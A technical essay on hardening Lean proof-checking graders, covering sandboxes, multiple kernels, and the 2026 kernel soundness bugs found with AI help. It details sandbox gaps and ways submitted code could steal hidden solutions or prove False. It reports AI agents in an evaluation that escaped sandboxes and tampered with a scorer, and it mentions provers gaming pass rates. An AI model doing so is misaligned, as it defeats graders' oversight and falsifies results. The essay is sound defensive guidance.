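The requirement for a clean start has caused the most confusion. The earlier documentation phrased it as a requirement that nobody had compiled the solution on the machine before. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev said that this didn't match his work at all. He formalises AI solutions to Erdős problems and compiles each file many times before it is finished. The rule exists because code that runs during compilation could rewrite the challenge file, and Comparator would then compare the solution with the wrong statement.

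Chris Henson suggested deleting the folder of build files or starting from a fresh copy of the project. A fresh copy is safer because deleting the build files doesn't restore a challenge file that somebody's code has changed. A grader can easily make a new copy of the organiser's project for each submission and add only the submitted file.

Rute thought that people like Alexeev should use Comparator even if they broke this rule, because the attacks the rule prevents were beyond almost all Lean users and the AI of the time. That is still good advice for someone checking their own work, but it is out of date for a grader. By September 2026, OpenAI's internal models had found three ways to derive a contradiction in Lean, though The Lean Language Reference notes that all of them needed deliberately constructed input.

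In December 2025, nobody in Rute's thread reported using Comparator for their results. Thomas Zhu said the Seed-Prover team had used what he called a crude check, which required no errors, no `sorry` warnings and only the three standard axioms. For final results, the team also tested whether the proved statement was definitionally equal to the original.

Part of the problem was installation. Hanson spent hours on a tiny test project that kept failing with a message about an "incompatible header", and Böving told him that the exporter had to be built with the same version of Lean as everything else. Morrison then arranged for each new version of Lean to get matching releases of both tools. Lean now includes an exporter of its own, and users can run Comparator with the command `lake comparator`. (Lake is Lean's build tool.)

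### The cost of a full recheck

Böving timed an early version on a new proof of an Erdős problem. The check took 20 seconds on one processor core with a downloaded copy of Mathlib, most of it spent building, exporting and reading the files. Buzzard had feared it would take an hour and found 20 seconds acceptable for a check that runs once. Böving thought it was far too slow for training, where he guessed a check should take a second or less. Limperg explained that speed matters in training because the expensive processors that run the model sit idle while the grader works through each batch of proofs.

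Böving mentioned that, as a shortcut, the exporter could write out a theorem from a trusted library as an axiom, without its proof, and Comparator could add it to the allowlist. He didn't want to build this into the official tool, because "it passed Comparator" would then have more than one meaning. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name. Rute wanted both a fast check for training and the full check for anything important, such as final benchmark results.

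This division seems sensible, provided that the fast version skips only the proofs in an unmodified Mathlib. The organiser already trusts those proofs, so skipping them reduces security only a little. If the fast version also skipped the separate process or the comparison of statements, it would reopen the loopholes that models tend to find during training.

### lake check

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes `lake check`, a single command introduced in Lean 4.35.0 that exports a project and rechecks it with Lean's official kernel, all inside a sandbox. The command also lists the axioms the project uses and fails if any is not standard. The `--paranoid` option adds several other kernels.

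Unlike Comparator, `lake check` needs no challenge file or configuration, so it is convenient for authors checking their own project or a library they depend on. It isn't enough for scoring, because it checks whatever the project builds by default. A submission that proves an easier theorem, or leaves out the required one, can still pass.

Both `lake check` and `lake comparator` return 0 if the proof passes and 1 if it fails. They return 2 if the check could not run, for example because the sandbox was missing. A grader should handle this third result separately, since counting it as a failure would penalise a prover for a fault in the organiser's setup.

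De Moura writes that the current approach to export doesn't scale to the largest projects, and mentions one repository with more than 50 million lines of Lean. He wants a more compact binary format and a way to recheck only what has changed. In the meantime, `lake comparator` can accept an export that someone else has prepared, such as a team with enough computing power to export a very long proof. Users don't have to trust whoever prepared it, because Comparator still compares the exported statement with the challenge and runs the exported proof through the kernel.

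The tools compare as follows:

| Tool | Reads | Detects | Trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| leanchecker, formerly lean4checker | The project's .olean files | Declarations that bypassed the kernel; errors in Lean's own record-keeping | The structure of the .olean files; the imports, unless `--fresh` is on; Lean's kernel |
| SafeVerify | The .olean files of a target and a submission | Bypassed declarations; missing or changed theorems and definitions; forbidden axioms; unsafe definitions | The structure of the .olean files; the target; all imports; Lean's kernel |
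| Comparator | Text exports of a challenge and a solution | Bypassed declarations; any change to the statement or the definitions behind it; forbidden axioms; malformed data in .olean files | The challenge and its imports; the build configuration; the sandbox; at least one of the kernels in use |
| `lake check` | A text export of one project | Bypassed declarations; non-standard axioms; malformed data in .olean files | The sandbox; at least one of the kernels in use; a reader who confirms that the theorem is the right one |

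## Sandboxing the build and protecting the grader

Comparator and `lake check` both depend on a sandbox, because Lean runs the submitter's code while it compiles the file. The Lean Language Reference warns that building a determined attacker's library without protection can compromise the whole system, "after which no further meaningful checks are possible". An organiser therefore has to consider everything that this code might reach, not only the challenge file:

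| What needs protection | What submitted code could do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge file and Comparator's configuration | Set an easier theorem or permit more axioms | A fresh copy for each run, in a place the build can't write to |
| Installed Lean and Mathlib files | Change the checker or a definition for later runs | Read-only access |
| Other entrants' work | Copy it or damage it | A separate build machine for each submission |
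| Hidden solutions | Copy the organiser's proof | No copy on the build machine |
| Score record | Enter a pass | No passwords or access tokens on the build machine |
| Network | Fetch a solution, leak data or attack other computers | No connection |
| Host computer | Take over the machine and everything on it | A virtual machine |

Theft of a hidden solution is the hardest of these attacks to detect afterwards. If submitted code finds the organiser's proof on the disk and copies it, the result is a valid proof of the right theorem, so Comparator will accept it.

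### What landrun blocks

The standalone version of Comparator uses landrun, which runs other programs under Landlock, a Linux security feature. Landlock lets a process give up some of its own rights, such as the right to write outside a certain folder (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). The process can do this without administrator rights but can't undo it later. Every process it starts inherits the restriction, so submitted code can't escape by launching a second program.

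Reservoir lists the permissions that Comparator grants:

| Step | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The entire file system | `/dev` and the project's `.lake` folder |
| Export | The entire file system | `/dev` |

(`/dev` is where Linux presents devices as files, and `.lake` is where Lean's build tool keeps its output.) These settings prevent a submission from overwriting the challenge file, but the submitted code can still read every file its user account can read, including any hidden solutions.

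The `.lake` folder normally also contains the project's copy of Mathlib, so a submission could alter that copy. This does little damage within a single run, because Comparator exports the challenge before it builds the solution. But if the next run reuses the folder, Lean might build that run's challenge on the altered definitions.

Landrun only partly blocks network access. According to *Landrun*, the program's README, it can block TCP connections on Linux 6.7 or later, but it doesn't cover UDP. Landlock itself gained rules for UDP only in Linux 7.2, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Since the build can read the whole disk, a hidden solution could leak through even one open protocol. It is safer to give the build machine no network connection and to download Mathlib before the submission arrives.

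### Local sockets and privileged users

Comparator's documentation recommends starting the tool with a system setting that also blocks local sockets, which are channels between programs on the same computer. Landlock restricts the sandboxed process, but not services outside the sandbox that the process contacts. If such a service writes files or starts programs on request, the submission could use it to do things the sandbox forbids.

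The documentation describes this as a vulnerability in landrun that Linux 7.1 will fix. The *Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) added a rule for these sockets, but upgrading Linux may not be enough, because Landlock blocks only the kinds of action that the sandboxing program specifies. The socket rule needs version 9 of Landlock's interface, and landrun's README describes support for version 5. Organisers should keep the extra setting until landrun uses the new rule.

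The documentation also says not to run Comparator as a privileged user. It doesn't give a reason, but one may be that Landlock can't yet stop a process from changing a file's permissions or owner, so only Linux's ordinary access rules prevent this. Those rules let an administrator change the permissions of almost any file, and let an ordinary user change the permissions of files they own. The build should therefore also run under an account that doesn't own the challenge file.

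### Checking that the sandbox is on

Landrun has a best-effort mode, off by default, that applies whatever restrictions the installed version of Linux supports. In this mode, if Linux is too old to have Landlock, landrun runs the program with no restrictions. LeanEval, a benchmark from Lean's developers that scores proofs with Comparator, listed this among the weak points of its setup in May 2026.

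LeanEval therefore tested the sandbox before every submission. A dummy submission tried to write to five places, and the test passed only if the one permitted write succeeded and the other four failed. Another test planted fake access tokens in the grader's environment variables, which are settings that a program normally passes to the programs it starts, and confirmed that submitted code couldn't read them.

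Organisers can also turn the sandbox off by mistake. Comparator includes a stand-in for developers whose computers don't support landrun. The documentation for the *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a program for marking coursework, warns that the stand-in provides no sandboxing and is unsuitable for untrusted submissions.

In the same month, LeanEval's maintainers tested whether a submission could leave a process running after the build to replace the compiled file before the export. The attempt failed because the sandbox blocked every program except Lean. Replacing the file would gain a submission little in its own run, since it already controls that file and Comparator rechecks the contents. A leftover process could do more harm to the next entrant's run. The maintainers warn that their result depends on a short list of permitted programs, so a grader should also end every process from a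 build before continuing.

The copy of Comparator that now comes with Lean uses a different sandboxing program, bubblewrap, according to LeanEval's *Lean Eval*. Bubblewrap relies on namespaces, a Linux feature that can give a process its own view of the file system. That view can omit a secret file, although Salaün notes that namespaces were not designed for access control. LeanEval makes its shared copy of Mathlib read-only inside the sandbox. It also tells users to install Lean and bubblewrap where submissions can't write, since a submission could otherwise replace the program that checks it.

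### Containers and virtual machines

A container, such as one made with Docker, packages a program with its own files. The organiser can leave out the hidden solutions, disconnect the network and limit the memory. Containers are already common for this work. Axiom used Docker for the Comparator service it hosts. In *Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?*, Voss (2025) asked how to run Lean code written by a language model. One reply suggested landrun, which Mathlib's automated checks use, and another described a Docker setup.

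Ordinary containers, landrun sandboxes and bubblewrap sandboxes all share the host's Linux kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can let code escape from any of them. A virtual machine runs its own operating system on simulated hardware, so code that takes over that system must still break through the software running the virtual machine to reach the host. Virtual machines usually start more slowly and use more memory than containers, but lightweight ones, called micro-VMs, reduce both startup time and memory use.

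In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their sandboxes, obtained private benchmark files and tried to tamper with the automated scorer, according to OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI responded by requiring micro-VMs throughout that research environment and at first blocking all outbound network access. The evaluation measured hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, so an AI prover working on mathematics is probably a milder threat. It would still be careless to let a prover work on the computer that grades it, especially if it can run commands there for hours.

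The grader should run on a separate machine that the prover can reach only by submitting a file. The checking code can be public; Comparator's is, and its guarantees don't depend on secrecy. Hidden solutions and the passwords for the score record must stay secret, so they should not be kept on a machine that runs submitted code.

For a small benchmark with public problems and no hidden solutions, Comparator's own sandbox on a disposable machine is probably enough. A competition with prize money has more to lose and should also use a virtual machine.

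### Separate build, export and check

A more cautious organiser can run Comparator's build, export and check on separate machines, not just in separate processes:

| Stage | Where it runs | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The organiser's server, which never runs submitted code | The submitter's files | The permitted Lean files, added to a fresh copy of the project |
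| Build | A disposable virtual machine with no network | The prepared project | The submission's own .olean files |
| Export | A second disposable virtual machine with no network | Those .olean files | A text export |
| Check | A trusted machine that never runs submitted code or loads its .olean files | The text export, and a challenge export made in advance | Accepted, rejected or could not check |
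| Record | The score database | The result and the submission's number | Nothing |

The build and export machines have their own read-only copies of Lean and Mathlib. A small control program moves files between stages. It should limit their size and treat them purely as data. It should also supply the submission's number itself, because if it took the number from the export, the proof could be credited to someone else.

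LeanEval's *Submit* describes a service that takes `Submission.lean` and any Lean files in the `Submission` folder, adds them to an unmodified copy of the problem's project, and ignores everything else. Sending an altered challenge file or build configuration therefore has no effect. LeanEval also keeps submitted source code and access credentials out of its public logs.

Existing tools support most of this layout. `lake comparator` accepts an export that someone else has prepared, so the checking machine only has to read text. The standalone Comparator can use a `.lake` folder from another machine, and then it doesn't rebuild the solution or rely on landrun to contain the build. The organiser should copy only the submission's own compiled files from that folder, because the submitted code could have changed the compiled challenge and Mathlib there. SafeVerify fits less well because its checking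 program has to load the submission's `.olean` file.

The scripts that connect the stages need as much care as the sandbox. LeanEval's security notes list 18 steps in an evaluation, from fetching the tools to the final kernel check, and only one of them, the sandboxed build of the solution, compiles submitted code. In April 2026, a change to the preparation script made it build submitter-controlled files outside the sandbox. The maintainers reversed the change in May. Comparator can't prevent such a mistake, because the unsandboxed build runs before Comparator starts.

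### Time and memory limits

Lean code can loop forever, and a short file can generate an enormous proof. Landlock doesn't limit processor time or memory, and landrun's README lists resource controls only as a future feature. Lean has its own limit on how much work the elaborator does, but a submitted file can turn it off. The organiser therefore has to set time and memory limits on the container or virtual machine.

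Memory and time limits affect which proofs pass. The example in Axiom's documentation for its Comparator service allows 4,096 MB of memory and 120 seconds, so a correct proof that needs three minutes would fail under those settings. A benchmark report should therefore state the limits, the type of processor, and the version of Lean.

According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026), Lean's kernel no longer computes natural numbers larger than 128 MB, which is more than 300 million decimal digits. This limit is meant to stop a short proof from making the kernel compute a number that fills many gigabytes. For example, 2^(2^40) takes a few characters to write, but storing its value would take about 137 GB.

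Few legitimate proofs should need numbers that large, but an organiser can raise the limit for any that do with the environment variable `LEAN_NAT_MAX_SIZE`. Two graders with different limits could then return different verdicts on the same proof, so this setting also belongs in the report.

A memory limit can also block some attacks. One bug in Lean's runtime, fixed in the same release, led to a false proof only on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory.

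A timeout means only that the grader didn't finish checking the proof, which may still be correct. For a leaderboard, the fairest rule is probably to count a timeout as unsolved but record it separately from a rejection. If timeouts were left out of the total, a prover could raise its pass rate by submitting files that never finish instead of files that would fail. A prover trained on that score might learn to do this.

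The pipeline should also record which stage timed out. A timeout during the build often means that a tactic searched for too long, which the submitter may be able to fix by replacing the search with its result. If the kernel timed out, the proof itself takes too long to check, and the submitter may need a different proof.

Some timeouts are the organiser's fault, for instance when too many checks run on one computer. Measuring processor time instead of elapsed time helps, and so does rerunning a timed-out submission once on an idle machine. If other jobs fill the disk, the grader should record "could not check", as it does when the sandbox is missing, and run the submission again. A submission that fills its own disk allowance has exceeded a limit, so it should count as unsolved.

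Public graders also need to limit each entrant's share of the machines. LeanEval allows four active submissions per owner, and if someone sends an identical submission, it returns the original receipt instead of repeating the work.

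## Soundness bugs in proof-checking kernels

Replay, export and a sandbox ensure that the kernel receives the submission's real declarations and that nobody interferes with the check. They don't protect against soundness bugs, which are errors that let the kernel accept a false theorem. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found at least eight soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel and its supporting code.

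### Why one contradiction is enough

People who look for soundness bugs usually try to make a kernel accept a proof of `False`, because everything else follows from it:

```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

A theorem that takes a proof `h` of `False` and returns a proof of any proposition `P` is legitimate, and it is normally harmless because nobody can supply `h`. If a kernel bug makes `False` provable, a file containing this theorem can prove whatever the challenge file asks for, as well as its negation. Such a proof needs no `sorry` and no added axiom, so it passes both the comparison of statements and the axiom check.

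A contradiction can come from the logic itself. The type theory that Per Martin-Löf proposed in 1971 had a type of all types, and Jean-Yves Girard soon found a contradiction in it. Every correctly written kernel for that theory would accept Girard's proof, so checking the proof with more kernels would not expose the problem.

More often the logic is sound but the kernel's code implements it incorrectly, for instance by skipping a check. Another kernel may well implement the same step correctly.

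The fault can also be in the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and large numbers while a program runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an example from April 2026. Testing a formally verified version of the compression library zlib on many generated inputs exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for its data. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, which the proof about zlib did not cover. It didn't lead to a proof of `False`, but Lean's official kernel depends on the same runtime.

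The string flaw that Trail of Bits found was also outside the kernel, and a strict axiom list was enough to stop it. An axiom list does not protect against the bugs below.

### An AI search in March

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search several proof checkers for proofs of `False`. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. The expert hints it used were better for some checkers than for others, so these counts can't be used to rank the checkers by reliability.

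The model's finding of zero bugs in Lean's official kernel turned out to be weak evidence that the kernel was sound. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, a record in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists one of the bugs found in July as affecting every version before 4.32.2. That bug was therefore presumably there in March, and the model missed it.

### A leftover variable

Patrick Hulin found the first of the July bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is #14484 in Lean's public list of reports and fixes.

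To check a statement about every number n, a kernel temporarily replaces n with a fresh variable. The variable has meaning only during the check, so a finished declaration must not contain it. Lean's kernel checked for leftover variables in theorems and ordinary definitions, but until the bug was fixed, it did not check for them in opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs.

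*Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the July 22 release notes, played down the danger. A malicious metaprogram could use the bug to prove `False`, but only while running in the same process as the kernel, where more direct attacks were already possible. Comparator was not affected, probably because its text format cannot represent such a variable.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A bug that did affect Comparator came three days later. The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture states that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing had never found a counterexample.

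On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug as #14576. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. Max and Thomas describe Kumar's disproof as a cheeky part of the launch of his company, which uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker he co-wrote. They say anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could find the cheat.

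The bug was in the kernel's code for inductive types. These two are harmless:

```
inductive Tagged (tag : Nat) (α : Type) where
  | mk : α → Tagged tag α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged 5 Tree → Tree
```

`Tagged` has two parameters, a number `tag` and a type `α`. Its constructor stores a value of type `α` and does not use `tag`, so `tag` is a phantom parameter. `Tree` is a nested inductive type because its constructor `node` stores a `Tree` wrapped in another inductive type.

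As de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains, the kernel lost track of phantom parameters when it removed the wrapping. For `Tree`, it would have worked like this:

1. The kernel generates an auxiliary type, a special copy of `Tagged` with 5 in place of `tag` and `Tree` in place of `α`.
2. The copy's constructor stores only a `Tree`. The 5 has disappeared, because the constructor never used `tag`.
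3. The kernel type-checks the copy, so it never checks that 5 is a natural number.

Since 5 is a number, nothing goes wrong here. But a malicious declaration could put an expression of the wrong type in place of 5, and the kernel would add the declaration to the environment without checking that expression. Later steps assume that everything in the environment is well typed, and Kumar's proof derived a contradiction by breaking this assumption.

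Triggering the bug required a metaprogram that sent the declaration directly to the kernel, because the elaborator checks the argument in ordinary source text and reports an error. The fix makes the kernel type-check these arguments itself. A follow-up change requires every occurrence of a type inside its own declaration to have exactly the parameters that the declaration gave it.

### Why nanoda accepted it too

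Nanoda did check the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but its old version had an unrelated bug in how it checked projections. A projection picks one field out of a structure, such as the first half of a pair, and records the name of the structure's type. The old version did not verify that name. Because of this bug, nanoda wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped, so the proof passed both checkers.

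Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its maintainer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that his AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available. Different people found several such bugs that summer, which fits Breitner's explanation but doesn't rule out that Kumar's model had seen Chen's report.

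The kernel lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. Mario Carneiro has been proving that lean4lean follows Lean's logic, but he had not yet reached inductive types. De Moura thinks completing this part of the proof would have exposed the bug.

*Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes for the fix, warned that Comparator had offered no protection and urged users to update nanoda as well. Lutra Security's record rates the bug's severity at 6.8 out of 10 and notes that an attacker needs the victim to run a metaprogram, for example by building a project. That condition may reassure a mathematician who builds only trusted projects, but a grader meets it with every submission.

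### The proposal to restrict metaprogramming

Since the attack needed a metaprogram, some people suggested removing or restricting metaprogramming in Lean. De Moura called this misguided. He argued that Lean's design treats the elaborator as untrusted, so soundness can't depend on the elaborator never building a bad proof term. An attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing an .olean file directly or changing the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad declarations on its own.

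This argument is right about where Lean should fix the bug but less convincing about what a grader should accept. If a grader takes only source files and builds them itself, a submitter has no direct way to supply an .olean file or change the grader's memory. They would need to run code during the build, which the restriction is meant to prevent. A solution to a competition problem seldom needs metaprograms of its own, so a benchmark could reasonably forbid them as an extra precaution. The rule would be hard to enforce because Lean offers so many ways to run code, and the grader would still need a sound kernel for submissions that got around it.

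Metaprogramming also helps investigators. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, points out that the elaborator would report an error if someone wrote the bad Collatz declaration back out as source text. An automated tool could try this with every declaration in a suspicious proof and list the failures. Lean's editor also produced an error when someone tried to inspect the Collatz declaration. Investigators can safely run such tests on the exported text because it contains no executable code from the submission.

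### OpenAI's bug hunt

After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. It found more programming mistakes, which the developers fixed in six changes. De Moura wrote in his August 1 postmortem that nanoda caught all of them.

The Lean Language Reference classifies three of the six as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. The other two changes tightened checks where nobody knew of a way to prove `False`. One of the soundness bugs involved clashes with names that the kernel generates internally for nested types, and another was in Lean's module system. In the third, the kernel failed to recognise some types that might turn out to be propositions.

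That last mistake matters because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, and therefore restricts how a program can extract data from a proof. If two proofs of the same proposition contained different numbers, say 0 and 1, and a program could read them, the equality of the proofs would give 0 = 1.

Selsam then reported three more ways to prove `False`, all found with OpenAI's internal models. The fixes first shipped in a patch release on August 21, described in *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), and then in version 4.34.0 in September.

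One of them, #14807, also involved the line between propositions and data. To find out whether a type was a proposition, the kernel computed that type's own type. If the computation got stuck, the kernel treated the type as data and skipped the restriction on reading it. It now rejects the declaration instead. The developers also found an old copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the kernel and fixed it separately. Nanoda had the same bug and accepted the false proof, while lean4lean is believed to be free of it.

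The bug in #14806 was in how the kernel cached earlier results. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are definitionally equal. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones, so it might accept A = B and B = C but reject A = C. To save time, the kernel cached positive results by merging equal expressions into groups. Once A, B and C were in one group, the kernel accepted A = C too.

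The new answer was correct, but it now depended on which questions had come before. A crafted input used this to make the kernel generate an inconsistent recursor, the rule for induction on a type. The recursor's type did not match the way it computed, which made `False` provable. The kernel now stores each answer only for the pair of expressions it tested. As a further precaution, it type-checks the recursors it generates, which it previously accepted unchecked. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for the original bug, and nanoda rejects both.

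Bug #14838 was in Lean's runtime. Lean counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits, so with enough references it overflowed and wrapped around, and Lean could then free memory that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove `False`. Lean now freezes the count when it overflows.

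The same patch release also dealt with GMP, the integer library in Lean's runtime. GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean's results unsound in rare cases, and the portable Linux releases of Lean had been using version 6.1.2. De Moura was comfortable with GMP because it is heavily tested, but that testing did not help users who had an old copy.

### Which bugs affected Comparator users

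De Moura writes that the Collatz bug and the first six mistakes Selsam found are reachable only through metaprogramming. A grader also needs to know whether these bugs can still be exploited after export. Comparator blocks attacks in which a metaprogram has to tamper with the kernel's process while it runs. But if the metaprogram only has to construct a strange declaration, Comparator will export that declaration and pass it to the same faulty kernel.

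| Fix | What was wrong | Comparator with Lean's kernel alone | Adding nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| #14498, for bug #14484 | Leftover variables in opaque definitions | Not affected | Not needed |
| #14607 | Other missing checks for leftover variables; possibly a soundness bug | Not affected | Not needed |
| #14609 | An error in the module system | Not affected | Not needed |
| #14616 | Clashes with the kernel's internal names | Not affected | Not needed |
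| #14577, for bug #14576 | Unchecked arguments for phantom parameters | Affected | Helped only if nanoda was up to date |
| #14613 | Unrecognised propositions | Affected | Helped |
| #14806 | Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Probably affected | Helped against both known exploits |
| #14807 | Stuck types treated as data | Probably affected | Did not help |
| #14838 | Overflowing reference count | Possibly affected, with 18 GB of free memory | Helped |

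The Lean Language Reference gives the verdicts on Comparator for the fixes in version 4.33.0. The notes for Lean 4.34.0 don't mention Comparator for the last three bugs, so those entries are inferred from the notes' warning that the bugs matter for proofs from untrusted sources, and from the fact that Comparator replays the submission through Lean's kernel. The inference is less certain for #14838, because it is unclear whether an exported proof could create enough references to trigger the bug.

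A grader that still runs an older version of Lean may have all of these bugs.

### Whether too much is in the kernel

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues that systems built around stored proofs, such as Lean, tend to put everything into the kernel, and that this made the Collatz bug possible. Isabelle follows an approach that Robin Milner devised in the 1970s, in which theorems belong to a protected data type that only the kernel's inference rules can produce. It therefore doesn't need to store complete proofs for later checking.

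The year's bugs partly support his view of inductive types. The Collatz bug and the name clashes arose in the kernel's code for inductive types, which Thomas also calls a vulnerable spot in Lean. In Isabelle's main logic, code outside the kernel constructs inductive types from simpler ones, so a mistake there normally produces an error rather than a false theorem. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models is a step toward this approach. It translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms that a checker can validate, and it caught both exploits for #14806.

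Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught the mistakes OpenAI found. Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

### Repairs after the bug hunt

On August 24, de Moura published a second postmortem, covering the whole bug hunt. According to de Moura, by October Arthur Adjedj was renovating the official kernel and working on simpler ones whose rules people could check more easily. The `--paranoid` option of `lake check` now also runs a version of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator. If memory becomes corrupted, this version stops with an error instead of silently giving a wrong answer, which addresses bugs like #14838.

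Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a Lean kernel with a proof of its own consistency. The proof shows that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning all its definitions and theorems can be interpreted there without contradiction. If the proof is right, it rules out programming mistakes like those behind the Collatz bug. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program.

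Relying on the consistency proof is also somewhat circular, because an AI system wrote it and Lean's official kernel checked it. A soundness bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but this seems unlikely, since the known bugs require deliberately constructed input and Breitner supervised the work closely.

### How much the bugs should lower trust

In his November post, Kevin Buzzard disagrees both with people who assume that any paper with Lean code is correct and with those who conclude from the soundness bug, and from AI's tendency to cheat, that a Lean check is worth very little. According to Xena, three of the papers in OpenAI's October release, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. A kernel catches mistakes of that sort even if it has an obscure bug in nested types.

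The 2026 bugs are a small worry for a person checking their own work, because none is known to have let an honest but mistaken proof pass. They matter more when an AI prover is being trained, because training rewards a false proof that passes as much as a correct one. Max, who is betting that Lean's checks will fail, thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of their bugs in a deliberate search or came across some while cheating in training. De Moura's account of Selsam's help describes a deliberate search, at least for the first six mistakes.

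Max wins the $256 if, within a year of their September post, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of discussion that includes two or more experienced Lean programmers. The Collatz file would not have qualified, since reviewers could easily see what it was doing. Thomas is betting that suspicious code will continue to stand out, but he makes an exception for very long proofs, because a language model can write 100 million lines of Lean and a short exploit in a proof that long would be much harder to find.

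## Checking one proof with several kernels

Once Comparator has exported a submission as text, any kernel that can read the format can check the proof again. According to slides from Lean (2026), there are kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and disagreement between them "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about one of these kernels, notes that Lean's developers have advertised external checkers since its early years, and that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3. But people used Lean 3 before AI models could search for such bugs.

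In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean library of 17 million lines containing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof, partly because several kernels written in different programming languages had accepted the exported proof.

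### Why a second kernel should help

*What is the kernel?* explains that Lean lets users extract finished proof terms and verify them without trusting the rest of the system. The export is plain data, so a submission's code can't tamper with the kernels. The grader passes a proof only if every kernel accepts it, so a bad proof passes only if every kernel wrongly accepts it. If people who write kernels separately seldom make the same mistake, a false pass should be much rarer with two kernels than with one.

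A grader can enforce all of this except the claim about mistakes, which depends on how people wrote the kernels and what the submitter is trying to do.

Suppose a kernel wrongly accepts 1 in every 1,000 bad proofs. This rate is invented, and surely too high for honest mistakes, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The chance that two kernels both accept a bad proof is the chance that the first accepts it, multiplied by the chance that the second accepts a proof that has already fooled the first:

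| How the kernels' errors are related | Second kernel accepts what fooled the first | Both accept | False passes in 10 million bad proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| One error in ten is shared | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| The second kernel has all of the first one's errors | Always | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |

If the two kernels share a tenth of their errors, false passes become about a hundred times more common than if the errors were independent. A third kernel helps only by rejecting invalid proofs that the other two accept.

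Error rates are also a poor guide to the risk from someone who deliberately searches for a bug, since one working exploit is enough. If each of two kernels independently had a one-in-five chance of containing an exploitable bug, there would be a 1 in 25 chance that both did. The attacker would then have to fit both exploits into a single proof, which can be difficult because each kernel would normally reject the exploit meant for the other.

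Getting a false proof past both kernels was easier in the Collatz case because, according to Lean's notes on version 4.32.2, the official kernel skipped one expression entirely, so that expression could contain anything that nanoda wrongly accepted. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs and one of the two kernels was out of date. That is reasonable, but the protection lasts only as long as a second bug is hard to find, and AI models are making it easier.

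People have directed the known searches for kernel bugs so far. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" that made it look that way. DeepSeek's prover benefited from the `apply?` bug, but that bug was outside the kernel.

### The kernels and their common ancestry

Lean now includes four kernels besides the official one:

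| Kernel | Language | Author | Shared with the official kernel | Proof that the kernel is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Rust | Chris Bailey | No code, but at least one bug | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | Mario Carneiro | Much of its design; Lean's runtime | In progress |
| con-leche | Lean | Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner | Lean's runtime | Consistency |
| con-ron | Rust | AI translation of con-leche, directed by Breitner | No runtime | Agreement with con-leche's algorithm |

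Nanoda is the main external checker. In January 2026 it checked Mathlib almost twice as fast as the official kernel. Bailey explained in a Lean community chat thread that nanoda does only one job, so it can use simpler data structures and memory management. An organiser can also configure which axioms it permits.

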